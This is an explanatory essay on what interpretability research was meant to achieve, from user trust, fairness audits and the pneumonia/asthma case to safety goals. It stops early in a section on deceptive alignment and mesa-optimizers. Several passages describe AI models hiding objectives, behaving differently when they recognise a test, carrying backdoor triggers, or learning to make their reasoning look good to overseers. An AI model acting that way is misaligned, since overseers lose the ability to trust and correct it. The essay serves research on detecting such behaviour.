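# Safety assurance as a goal of interpretability: from user trust and fair decisions to hidden objectives, worst cases and dangerous capabilities

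## What interpretability was asked to do in 2016 and 2017

Interpretability research studies what a trained machine-learning model has learned and why it produces its outputs. The work ranges from highlighting the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier to tracing a computation through a language model component by component. Around 2016, most of the reasons for wanting interpretability concerned people who had to use predictions or were affected by them, such as a doctor deciding whether to rely on a risk score or a defendant whom a court's software rated as likely to reoffend. Researchers who worry about much more capable systems have since added other reasons. They want to know whether a model has undisclosed aims, whether it will behave acceptably on every input, and which dangerous things it can do.

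Many of them hope that mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to work out a network's internal machinery, will deliver this. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of that branch, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that many studies assume mechanistic understanding makes systems safer, but that this assumption is largely untested. Testing it requires knowing which kind of evidence each goal needs, so the kinds of evidence have to come first.

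### Three grades of evidence about a model

A trained model is a function that takes an input $x$ (an image, a patient record, a stretch of text) and returns an output $f_\theta(x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A neural network computes its output in layers, $f_\theta(x) = f_L(\dots f_2(f_1(x)))$, and the intermediate results $h_1(x), h_2(x), \dots$ are its activations. Anyone who has the parameters can inspect every step, but the amount of computation makes it hard to understand. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) gives ResNet as an example, an image classifier that has about 50 million parameters and performs about ten billion arithmetic operations to classify one picture.

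A black-box method uses only the inputs $x$ that a tester picks and the outputs $f_\theta(x)$ that the system returns. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least this much access, partly because the results are faithful to how the system behaves in practice. That is true for the inputs tested, but Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out that there are far too many possible inputs to cover, so testers have to guess which ones matter. They add that such testing has proved unreliable at catching failures outside the usual test sets, including backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on bad behaviour).

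A white-box method uses a network's weights, activations or gradients, which measure how much an output changes when an input or a parameter changes slightly. Definitions of the term vary slightly. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts the training data as part of white-box access, while Casper and colleagues put data and documentation in a separate category, "outside-the-box". The distinction matters to an auditor negotiating for documents, but it doesn't affect what can be learned from a network's internals.

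A white-box method can use a model's internals without explaining how the model works, a distinction that is easily lost. A probe, for instance, is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read some property off the activations $h_\ell(x)$, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the later layers may or may not use it. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field's vocabulary, recall that badly designed probes even seemed to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones. An auditor can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on new examples, to see whether a dormant ability surfaces. If it does, the auditor has observed new outputs but has not learned how the model produces them. Casper and colleagues list fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability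 as separate techniques, both unavailable to someone who can only send queries.

With a mechanistic method, a researcher claims that a component computes a particular quantity and that later components use it to produce the output. The researcher usually checks this claim with an intervention, overwriting the component's activation with a different value, letting the rest of the network run, and comparing the new output with what the claim predicts. Saphra and Wiegreffe give the induction head as an example. A language model that reads "ABABA" can predict "B" because some of its attention heads (units that move information between positions in a text) locate an earlier "A" while others retrieve whatever came after it.

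Not everyone uses "mechanistic" this strictly, but Barez and colleagues do. They require both work on the internals and causal claims backed by interventions, so a plain probe fails their test, though it can pass once someone uses the direction it found to change the model's behaviour. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adds that an explanation must refer to real entities inside the model and yield falsifiable predictions. Some researchers also require the whole causal path from input to output, which would exclude induction heads because they cover only part of it. Others use the word more loosely. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that researchers now often class probing as mechanistic, and Saphra and Wiegreffe found the word used for any look at a model's internals and even for whatever one particular community publishes. Whether a goal needs mechanistic methods is an open question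 only under the narrow definition, because if every look at the weights counts as mechanistic, then every goal that needs the weights needs mechanistic methods by definition.

### Lipton's five desiderata

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers kept claiming interpretability without saying what it was or what it was for. He asked in passing whether it simply meant a low-level mechanistic understanding and, if so, whether that meant understanding the features, the parameters, the model or the training algorithm. He then searched the literature for the purposes interpretability was meant to serve. He reasoned that the standard scores for supervised learning (training on examples that come with the right answer) need only predictions and right answers, so anyone who also asks for an interpretation must want something the scores don't measure. For example,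 a hiring algorithm ought to serve productivity, ethics and the law, but developers typically cannot optimise the last two directly.

Lipton identified five things people want from interpretability, and criticised the most popular, trust. If trust means confidence that a model is accurate, then measuring its accuracy should be enough, and interpretability is unnecessary. If it means feeling at ease with a model one understands, the understanding may serve no purpose beyond the feeling. Trust involves more when the training objective differs from the real one, as with a model that forecasts crime to help a police force decide where to send officers. One might trust its forecasts and still not trust it to account for racial bias in its data, or for its own part in over-policing the neighbourhoods it flags. Lipton also mentions trust as willingness to hand over control, which depends on which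 cases a model gets wrong as well as how many. Relying on a model that errs only where people err makes nothing worse, but a model that fails on cases people find easy may always need a supervisor.

Lipton used "causality" to mean causality in the world, whereas mechanistic work makes causal claims about the network. A scientist who can read a regression model might find a strong association between thalidomide and birth defects, or between smoking and lung cancer, and form a causal hypothesis to test by experiment. The association alone doesn't establish that one causes the other, since an unobserved factor may cause both.

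Transferability concerns how a model performs in situations unlike its training data. Developers normally split one pool of examples at random into a training set and a test set, so a good test score shows that the model does well on similar examples. Lipton's main example of a failure is a model that predicts deaths from pneumonia. He also includes settings where people try to manipulate the model's output. Someone can make an image classifier fail with changes too small for a human to notice. Borrowers can game credit scores too. The credit-scoring company FICO trained its models with logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, and gave interpretability as a reason. Yet borrowers can improve the debt ratio used in the score, without becoming more likely to repay, by asking for a higher credit line and spending no more than before.

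To illustrate informativeness, he imagines a PhD student asking her advisor where to send a paper. The advisor could correctly name one conference and still teach her almost nothing she could combine with what she already knows. A diagnostic model that points to similar past cases gives a doctor more useful information than a label alone, even if it doesn't explain how the model works internally.

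The remaining goal is fair and ethical decision-making. Lipton's example is software that predicts recidivism, which courts were already using to decide whom to release or detain. Accuracy offers little assurance that such predictions do not discriminate by race. European regulations then in preparation proposed a right to an explanation and said that people should be able to contest automated decisions. Lipton concluded that an explanation would have to contain falsifiable claims, but he left open how anyone would prove one correct and "not merely appeasing".

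Lipton described two ways to meet these wants. One is transparency, which can mean that a person can step through the whole calculation, that each part has a plain meaning, or that the training algorithm has known properties. The other is post-hoc explanation, an account of an output given after the fact that need not describe how the model computed it. LIME is a post-hoc method that fits a simple linear model to a complicated one near a single input, and it needs only black-box access. Lipton warned that developers might, deliberately or not, tune post-hoc explanations until they were plausible but misleading, much as talk of "leadership" in college admissions has disguised discrimination. Gilpin and colleagues called it unethical to optimise an explanation so that it hides a system's undesirable attributes.

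### The pneumonia model

In 2015 Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, had told the pneumonia story that Lipton used. It goes back to the mid-1990s, when a large project tried out machine learning on a practical problem: which pneumonia patients should a hospital admit, and which could it treat as outpatients? The models predicted each patient's probability of death, and neural networks did it best. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing gives 0.5.)

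Another system in the project was less accurate but learned rules that people could read. One of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. This looked absurd because doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor, but the pattern was in the data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care was so effective that they died less often than other patients. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) adds that asthmatics probably notice breathing trouble early and reach a doctor sooner.

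A little notation shows where the danger lies. Write $Y=1$ for death, $x$ for the patient's record and $t$ for the care the patient receives. A model trained on past outcomes estimates

$$P(Y=1\mid x)=\sum_t P(Y=1\mid x,t)\,P(t\mid x),$$

which averages over the care that hospitals used to give to patients like this one. A hospital deciding whom to admit needs another number, the risk if it sends this patient home. Suppose (these figures are invented) that asthmatics die 5% of the time in intensive care and 25% of the time at home, and that 95% of them get intensive care. The model then reports $0.95\times 5\% + 0.05\times 25\% = 6\%$, and it is correct. In the dataset that Caruana and colleagues analysed, 10.86% of all patients died, so 6% looks safe, and a hospital that acts on it sends home people who face a risk of 25%. No test set drawn from the same records would catch this, because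 the test patients received the same care as the training patients.

Caruana notes that an insurer could use the same model without harm, because an insurer wants to know patients' risk under the care they actually receive.

The project chose logistic regression over the neural networks because the team worried about what else the networks might have learned. The asthma pattern alone would not have forced that choice, since Caruana and colleagues list several ways to repair it, such as retraining without the asthmatics or removing the asthma feature. The logistic regression had learned the same pattern, and fixing it required changing one weight. But pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, may also have received aggressive treatment, in which case a network could have learned to treat pregnancy as protective.

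Caruana and colleagues report no test that found the asthma pattern in the networks. They inferred that the more accurate networks must have learned it because the rule learner had. The inference is a good one, and a black-box test could have checked it by giving a network the same record twice, with the asthma entry switched on and then off, and comparing the two predicted risks. But this test only works if someone already suspects the pattern. The records that Caruana and colleagues went back to had 46 features. A tester could flip these one at a time, but they form 1,035 pairs and even more combinations of three.

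Their own answer was a model that leaves less to suspect. They trained it on 9,847 of the 14,199 patients in one of the old datasets and tested it on the rest. It has the form

$$g(E[y])=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i\neq j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j),$$

where each $f_j$ is a curve that one can plot for a single feature, each $f_{ij}$ is a heat map for a pair (they kept ten pairs), and $g$ turns a probability into a score that adds up. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, so on this dataset legibility cost nothing. Asthma turned up on its own graph, where an expert could delete or redraw it. So did two patterns that the original project had missed: chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect early and aggressive care again.

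*Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes the repair on a later model of the same kind. The edit resets asthma to average risk, which is conservative because the risk for asthmatics should arguably be set higher. It also smooths out a 4.89% jump in the predicted likelihood of death between ages 86 and 87.

In a model like this, the plotted curve for a feature is the part of the computation that handles that feature, so reading the curve shows exactly how much deleting it would change the score. Deep networks have no such curves, so mechanistic researchers have to look for the parts that handle a feature and then run separate experiments to check that they found them.

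### The argument from incomplete problem statements

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, gave a general reason why cases like this call for explanation: the problem statement is incomplete, so something people care about is missing from the objective and the tests. Many systems do not need explanation, they argue, either because mistakes have minor consequences or because long use has validated the system. Their examples are ad servers, the sorting of post by postal code and aircraft collision avoidance. Incompleteness is different from uncertainty. Engineers can quantify the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position and reason with it, but they cannot do this for a consideration that nobody wrote down. If the system can show its reasoning, a person can compare that reasoning with the unwritten considerations and at least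 see where it falls short.

They give five scenarios. A scientist wants knowledge but cannot specify in advance what would count as knowledge. The builder of a complex system wants it to be safe but cannot test it end to end, because no one can list every scenario in which it might fail, and computing the output for every possible input may be infeasible. A lender wants a fair classifier, but fairness is too abstract to encode fully, or the bias is one nobody anticipated. A clinic's system optimises cholesterol control but does not account for whether patients will stick to the treatment, so its stated objective is a poor proxy for the real one. Sometimes two well-defined aims compete, such as privacy and predictive accuracy, and someone has to settle the trade-off case by case.

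Doshi-Velez and Kim test an explanation by its use to people, such as whether doctors make better diagnoses with it or whether a layperson can predict the model's output from it. Where experiments on people are too costly, a formal stand-in such as sparsity may do, preferably one that earlier experiments on people have validated. None of these tests requires the explanation to describe what happens inside the model. A year later, Gilpin and colleagues distinguished whether a person can follow an explanation from how complete it is, meaning how many situations it lets someone anticipate. Tests like Doshi-Velez and Kim's can confuse the two. A printout of every parameter, for example, is complete, but a person can't follow it. Gilpin and colleagues also repeat a warning that relying on human ratings, which favour simple descriptions, can lead researchers to build persuasive systems instead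 of transparent ones.

### What the two lists leave out

Safety was an explicit goal of interpretability in 2017. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagine someone who wants to check that a self-driving car is generally safe in cities without listing every scenario. Lipton discusses adversaries, and both papers discuss objectives that fail to match what people want. So these lists differ from the later ones in something narrower than whether they include safety.

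Lipton's adversaries are outsiders who fool the model by doctoring an image or gaming a credit score. He and Gilpin and colleagues also discuss misleading explanations, but ones that developers have tuned. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's clinic example, the designers chose the mismatched objective, and anyone with the specification can look it up. None of them considers a model that hides an aim of its own from the people examining it. An example is deceptive alignment, a hypothesised case in which a model behaves well in training because it aims to do something else later. This possibility matters for black-box tests such as flipping the asthma entry, which works because the network responds to a test record just as it would to a real patient. If a model can recognise a test and behaves differently in one, black-box results no longer reliably show how it behaves in practice.

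Then there is the reach of the claim. Doshi-Velez and Kim take the impossibility of checking every input as a reason to look at explanations. They do not ask for a guarantee that covers every input anyway. With $D$ for the distribution of inputs that a model usually meets and $S$ for some stated set of inputs, the two kinds of assurance are

$$\text{average-case: } P_{x\sim D}\big[f_\theta(x)\text{ is acceptable}\big]\ge 1-\varepsilon, \qquad \text{worst-case: } f_\theta(x)\text{ is acceptable for every }x\in S.$$

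A model with one hidden trigger phrase can satisfy the average-case claim with a tiny $\varepsilon$, because the phrase almost never appears, but still fail the worst-case claim.

Neither paper called for an inventory of what a model can do. Lipton focused mainly on supervised learning, where the question hardly arises. The pneumonia network, for example, returned a probability of death, so nobody needed a list of its other capabilities. A general-purpose language model can produce text ranging from a recipe to working malware. By 2024, Casper and colleagues were listing stronger assurance about a system's knowledge and capabilities as one benefit that interpretability tools could offer auditors.

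The older agenda was still current in 2019, when Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues reviewed some 400 contributions in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. They identified nine goals: versions of Lipton's five, plus confidence (roughly, stability), accessibility, interactivity and privacy awareness. They also matched each goal with the people who want it. Developers appear only under confidence and under informativeness, which is assigned to everybody. Barez and colleagues, by contrast, judge mechanistic methods by whether the methods help with tasks such as detecting deceptive behaviour and identifying dangerous capabilities, and ask whether other methods would do just as well.

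The table takes the audiences for Lipton's five goals from Barredo Arrieta and colleagues. The coverage entries are inferences from the examples given with each goal, and some goals fit two coverage categories. "Typical inputs" means inputs like those the model usually receives.

| Goal | Who asks | What the claim covers | Is the model presumed not to conceal anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Domain experts, people affected by decisions | Typical inputs | Yes |
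| Causality | Domain experts, managers, regulators | Typical inputs | Yes |
| Transferability | Domain experts, data scientists | Typical inputs of the new setting | Yes |
| Informativeness | Everyone | One decision | Yes |
| Fair and ethical decisions | People affected by decisions, regulators | One decision when someone contests it; typical inputs when the charge is discrimination against a group | Yes |
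| Safety, as in Doshi-Velez and Kim | Engineers, users | Typical inputs, plus failures nobody thought to list | Yes |
| Finding hidden objectives | Developers, outside auditors | All inputs on which the aim could show itself | No |
| Worst-case assurance | Developers, regulators | All inputs in a stated set | No |
| Listing dangerous capabilities | Developers, outside auditors, governments | All inputs, including whatever prompting or fine-tuning could bring out | No |

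## How far the older goals needed knowledge of a model's internals, 2016 to 2022

For most of the older goals, researchers had methods that needed only a model's inputs and outputs. Some of these worked well enough that examining the model's internals would have added little. The hard cases were models that had learned something wrong that nobody suspected, and the white-box explanations of the period did not clearly do better on them.

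### Trust

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME to help people decide whether to act on a single prediction and whether to deploy a model. Suppose an image classifier has labelled a photo "wolf". LIME splits the photo into patches of similar pixels, makes many copies, each with a random set of patches greyed out, and records the classifier's probability of "wolf" for each copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts this probability from which patches are visible, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model can use only a few patches, say ten, and those patches and their coefficients are the explanation. With text, LIME removes words instead.

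Write $x$ for the photo, $f$ for the classifier's probability, $z$ for an altered copy and $z'$ for the list of ones and zeros that records which patches of $z$ are visible. LIME looks for

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2},$$

where $g(z')=w\cdot z'$ is the linear model, $D$ is a distance between images, $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls off with distance, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty that rules out any $g$ with more than $K$ nonzero weights. Nothing in the formula refers to the inside of $f$.

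When Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers simple enough that they knew which features mattered, it recovered more than 90% of them. But LIME can't explain a classifier that labels sepia photos "retro", because no set of image patches can express that rule. It also works poorly when a classifier's output is highly nonlinear even close to $x$, because no linear model will fit it well there.

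In their best-known experiment, they deliberately trained a bad classifier, using 20 photos in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photos, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight predictions were right, and the two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 named snow or the background as something it might be using. After the students saw LIME's explanations for the same ten photos, 3 trusted it and 25 named the snow.

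Ribeiro and colleagues admit that the sample is small. The study also had no control group that looked at the photos twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from the second look. Nearly half the students had spotted the snow from the outputs alone, helped by two errors that both pointed to it.

In a less famous but more impressive experiment from the same paper, a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "atheism" and "Christianity" got 94% of held-out posts right. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. On web pages about the same two subjects, its accuracy was 57.3%. A second version, trained after the researchers had removed many such words, scored 88.6% on the held-out posts and 69.0% on the web pages. Crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning were good at using the explanations to pick the second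 classifier as the better one, despite its lower held-out accuracy.

These results are from 2016, on small classifiers. Researchers still haven't settled whether explanations help people make better decisions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separates the effect of seeing a prediction from the further effect of seeing its explanation, and describes it as unclear whether explanations improve decisions or mostly change people's confidence. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes the earlier research as mixed. Well-designed explanations can help people judge whether an output is correct, while overly complex ones can mislead them when the AI is wrong. People often accept bad advice and reject good advice, and even teams that beat unaided humans often fail to beat the AI alone. Lipton's distinction between warranted trust and feeling at ease has held up well.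 The difficulty in these studies is how people use explanations, and access to the weights may not ease it.

### Fair decisions

Counting a system's errors shows whether they fall more heavily on one group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call a measure "oblivious" if it depends only on the predictions, the true outcomes and people's group membership. The following invented example has 1,000 defendants in each of two groups.

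| | Blue group | Green group |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 500 | 500 |
| Of these, rated high risk | 200 | 100 |
| Reoffended | 500 | 500 |
| Of these, rated high risk | 400 | 300 |

The false-positive rate is the share of people rated high risk among those who did not reoffend. With $\hat Y=1$ for a high-risk rating, $Y=0$ for someone who did not reoffend and $G$ for the group,

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=0,G=\text{blue})=\tfrac{200}{500}=40\%,\qquad P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=0,G=\text{green})=\tfrac{100}{500}=20\%.$$

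The ratings are right 70% of the time in both groups, so overall accuracy does not show the difference. Hardt and colleagues propose a standard they call equalized odds, which requires the groups to have the same false-positive rate and the same true-positive rate (the share rated high risk among those who reoffended). They also show how to repair a score that violates this standard by adjusting the cut-offs for each group. The repair requires the score, the outcomes and the group labels, but no retraining or inspection of the model.

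The news organisation ProPublica did this kind of count on COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the ratings of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the share who had received a high rating (the false-positive rate) was about 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely to have received a low rating. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in how the reporters built their dataset had inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, but had made little difference to the false-positive rates.

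Counting doesn't settle which rates ought to be equal or why a gap exists. On the first question, Hardt and colleagues cite a proof by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan that a score whose risk estimates are accurate within each group will in general violate equalized odds, so a court may have to choose between the two. On the second, they prove that two situations can produce identical statistics even though their causes differ and most people would judge their fairness differently, so no oblivious test can tell them apart. They add that having the model's formula doesn't settle the matter, because going further takes subjective interpretation or causal assumptions about particular features. Much of what an auditor would still need to know is about the society that produced the data.

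### An answer for a rejected applicant

Group rates do little to help a person understand why a bank refused her a loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose telling her the smallest change that would have produced a different decision. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 is told that he would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. They want such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or work out what to change. They read the EU's data-protection regulation as creating no binding right to an explanation, but suggest that organisations offer counterfactuals anyway.

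To find one, they search for an altered record $x'$ that is close to the real record $x$ but gets the desired output $y'$:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2+d(x,x'),\qquad d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}.$$

Raising $\lambda$ forces the output towards $y'$, while $d$ keeps the record close to the original. $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ measures how much feature $k$ usually varies between people, so a one-point change in a grade average adds more to the distance than a one-point change in an exam score. This distance also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps explanations short.

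Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small neural network, with 941 weights, that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. One black student with an exam score of 28.0 had a predicted grade well below average. According to the counterfactual, her prediction would have been average if she had scored 33.5 and been white. This shows that the prediction depended on race, but a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not prove that race was irrelevant. Wachter and colleagues say that large-scale statistics are better for finding systematic bias.

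Their search made limited use of the network's internals, because the optimiser they chose follows gradients. But the definition doesn't require this, and one can check a counterfactual with a single query, by resubmitting the application with the higher income and seeing whether the answer changes. That comes close to the falsifiable explanation Lipton asked for. However, a counterfactual describes only the model. It treats the features as independent of one another and does not claim that earning more would make anyone more likely to repay.

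### Models simple enough to read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against explaining opaque models when the stakes are high. If an explanation agreed with the model everywhere and for the same reasons, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. So a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it is wrong in a tenth of cases, a judge can't know whether a given defendant's case is one of them.

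An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model works. ProPublica counted COMPAS's errors and also fitted a linear model to its scores. In that linear model, race still helped predict the scores after allowing for age and criminal history, which ProPublica took as evidence that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race, except through its correlation with age and criminal history. This objection doesn't affect the false-positive rates, because they measure COMPAS's errors rather than how it works.

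Her alternative is to train models that people can read. CORELS, an algorithm for finding short lists of rules, minimises

$$\frac{\text{number of training mistakes}}{n}+\lambda\times(\text{number of rules}),$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples. With $\lambda=0.01$, a rule earns its place only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. On the Broward County data, CORELS produced three rules. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. Everyone else gets a prediction of no arrest. The list has similar true- and false-positive rates to COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. Rudin points out that a long form also invites typing errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, and the errors are independent, then $1-0.99^{130}\approx 73\%$ of forms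 contain at least one.

She denies that readable models must be less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features. In a project she worked on to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, and the team gained more from reading the results and fixing the data. The pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues also supports her view. She also thinks that counterfactuals are not enough for high-stakes decisions, partly because people often have to combine a score with facts it does not include. The COMPAS score, for instance, does not include the seriousness of the current crime, so the judge has to consider that separately and may not know that it was left out.

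Rudin would forbid black boxes for certain decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. But she concedes that readable models take more expertise and computation to build, that companies profit from secrecy, and that interpretability is much harder to define for images. To understand a readable model, such as one made of three rules, people need to see its internals but don't need to run experiments on them. COMPAS is a black box because its owner keeps it secret, and its documentation suggests that people could understand it if they were allowed to see it.

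### Testing the explanations

Saliency maps were the popular explanations for images. They highlight the pixels where a small change would most affect the output. In the simplest version, the map is the gradient $\partial f/\partial x$, so the method is white-box. Lipton noted that moving a single pixel may give a very different map. Rudin showed a photo of a dog whose map for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as its map for "transverse flute".

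In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depend on the model at all. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, which destroys what the network has learned. A map that explains the network should change as a result. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of the training set but could only guess on new images. They then compared the maps from these networks with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

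Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. Guided BackProp, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed, as did a variant that combines it with GradCAM. Their maps did not change no matter how many layers the researchers scrambled. Two other methods gave mixed results. Their maps no longer resembled the originals numerically when the signs of the values were taken into account, but a person could still make out the bird in the picture. Adebayo and colleagues compare the failed methods to an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a model and produces strikingly similar images.

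*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes depends on the data. Both plain gradients and Guided BackProp passed a modified check on images built from several objects, only one of which determined the label. Failing the original check is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed. There was already little reason to trust a method just because it passed, since a map can depend on the model's weights and still be wrong about them.

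A harder test is whether an explanation can reveal a flaw that nobody is looking for, like the asthma pattern. Rudin claimed that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed one such flaw, a network's use of the word "portable" in X-ray images. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted flaws of this kind. In one dataset of hand X-rays, they pasted a hospital tag onto all the images of children before puberty, so that a network could learn to read the tag instead of the bones. Other networks learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background.

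To confirm that a network had learned the flaw, they added the tag to X-rays it had placed in another age group and counted how often its answer switched to "pre-puberty". They called a network flawed if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if the rate stayed below 10% for every signal and class. They then compared saliency maps using a visual similarity score, where 1 means identical.

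When the tag was in the picture, maps from the flawed network scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against an ideal map that highlights only the tag. Maps from the normal network, which ignored the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61. On photos of dogs, the plain gradient came closer to the ideal for the normal network (0.76) than for the flawed one (0.71). A highlighted tag was therefore poor evidence that a network relied on it. All the methods did poorly on the blurred background.

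When the hand X-rays had no tag, the two networks' maps had similarity scores between 0.35 and 0.39 for three of the four methods, and 0.75 for Guided BackProp. Adebayo and colleagues count this as a failure to reveal the flaw. By their rule of thumb, scores under 0.4 mean weak similarity, so the maps did differ for those three methods. But an engineer who has only the flawed network has no other maps to compare.

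Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some participants saw no explanation. Others saw a saliency map, a ranking of the training examples that most influenced the prediction, or the results of TCAV, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names. Among people who had not been warned about spurious signals, the flawed model got a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of them. The researchers conclude that nobody in these groups definitively rejected it. Among people who had been warned, only those using TCAV definitively rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

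The conclusion is slightly harsher than the median ratings support. Unwarned participants who saw saliency maps or TCAV gave the normal model a 4 and the flawed one a 3, which may be a faint signal. Those who saw the ranking of training examples gave both models a 3, so that explanation seems to have made people warier of both. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some post-hoc explanations may detect unknown spurious correlations, but it concedes that researchers have no agreed way to compare explanation methods.

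Adebayo and colleagues used a black-box test to confirm that their networks were flawed. Like flipping the asthma entry, this test requires someone to suspect the flaw first. Explanations would be most valuable when nobody suspects a flaw, but the ones they tested did worst in that case. A dishonest model owner can also make such explanations look innocent, and a deceptive model would raise a similar worry.

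### Which goals outputs could meet

A model's outputs were enough to measure discrimination between groups, if someone recorded the outcomes and chose a standard of fairness. They were also enough to give a rejected applicant a checkable answer. Informativeness is an even less demanding goal. Adebayo and colleagues cite a large study of image tasks in which highlighting important pixels helped people no more than showing them similar training images. Causality, in Lipton's sense, requires evidence about the world, which neither a model's outputs nor its internals provide.

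Black-box methods had the most difficulty with transferability and with the kinds of trust and safety that depend on it. Ribeiro and colleagues exposed the newsgroup classifier's failure by testing it on web pages they had collected, but they first had to know that newsgroup posts were a bad sample. The same problem arises with a network, mentioned by Adebayo and colleagues, that detected hip fractures partly by the type of scanner. In the 2022 experiments, saliency maps, TCAV and the ranking of training examples all used gradients, which require white-box access, but the problem persisted. None of these methods was mechanistic in the narrow sense, and it remained an open question whether a mechanistic one would have exposed a flaw that nobody suspected.

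## How the stated goals changed, 2018 to 2025

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) suggested using interpretability tools to train models as well as to explain them. It describes interactive displays for an image classifier called GoogLeNet. One display pairs each neuron with a picture of what activates it. A viewer looking at a photo of a Labrador can see that the network detected floppy ears, and how much this raised the score for "Labrador retriever".

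Near the end, the article discusses human feedback, which trains a model to produce outputs that people judge to be better. People can't correct faults they don't notice, such as a bias too subtle to spot or a bad decision whose consequences never arise in training. If they could also see how the model reached its decision, they might be able to train it to decide well for the right reasons.

Lipton could have used the same example of bias, but Olah and colleagues add a warning that goes beyond his. Developers would be training the model to look right in their interface, so it might end up fooling them. To see how, suppose that training maximises

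$$r\big(f_\theta(x)\big)+\lambda\, s\big(h_\theta(x)\big),$$

where $r$ is people's rating of the output, $s$ is their rating of what the interface shows of the activations $h_\theta(x)$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second rating counts. A model can raise $s$ by reasoning better. It can also raise $s$ by carrying out the same bad reasoning in a form that looks good in the interface, and training rewards both equally. Lipton worried about developers who tune explanations until they are plausible. Here an explanation could become misleading even though the developers wanted it to be accurate.

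### Deceptive alignment

A year later, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) described how a model might come to mislead its developers strategically. The paper is about mesa-optimizers, which are trained models that themselves search for actions that achieve some objective. A mesa-optimizer's objective may differ from the one its developers trained it on, because training selects for behaviour and different objectives can produce the same behaviour. Suppose developers reward a model for lamp light, and in training the lamp turns on ten seconds after each button press and at no other time. A model that seeks lamp light and a model that seeks button presses will both press the button as often as they can, so they will score the same.

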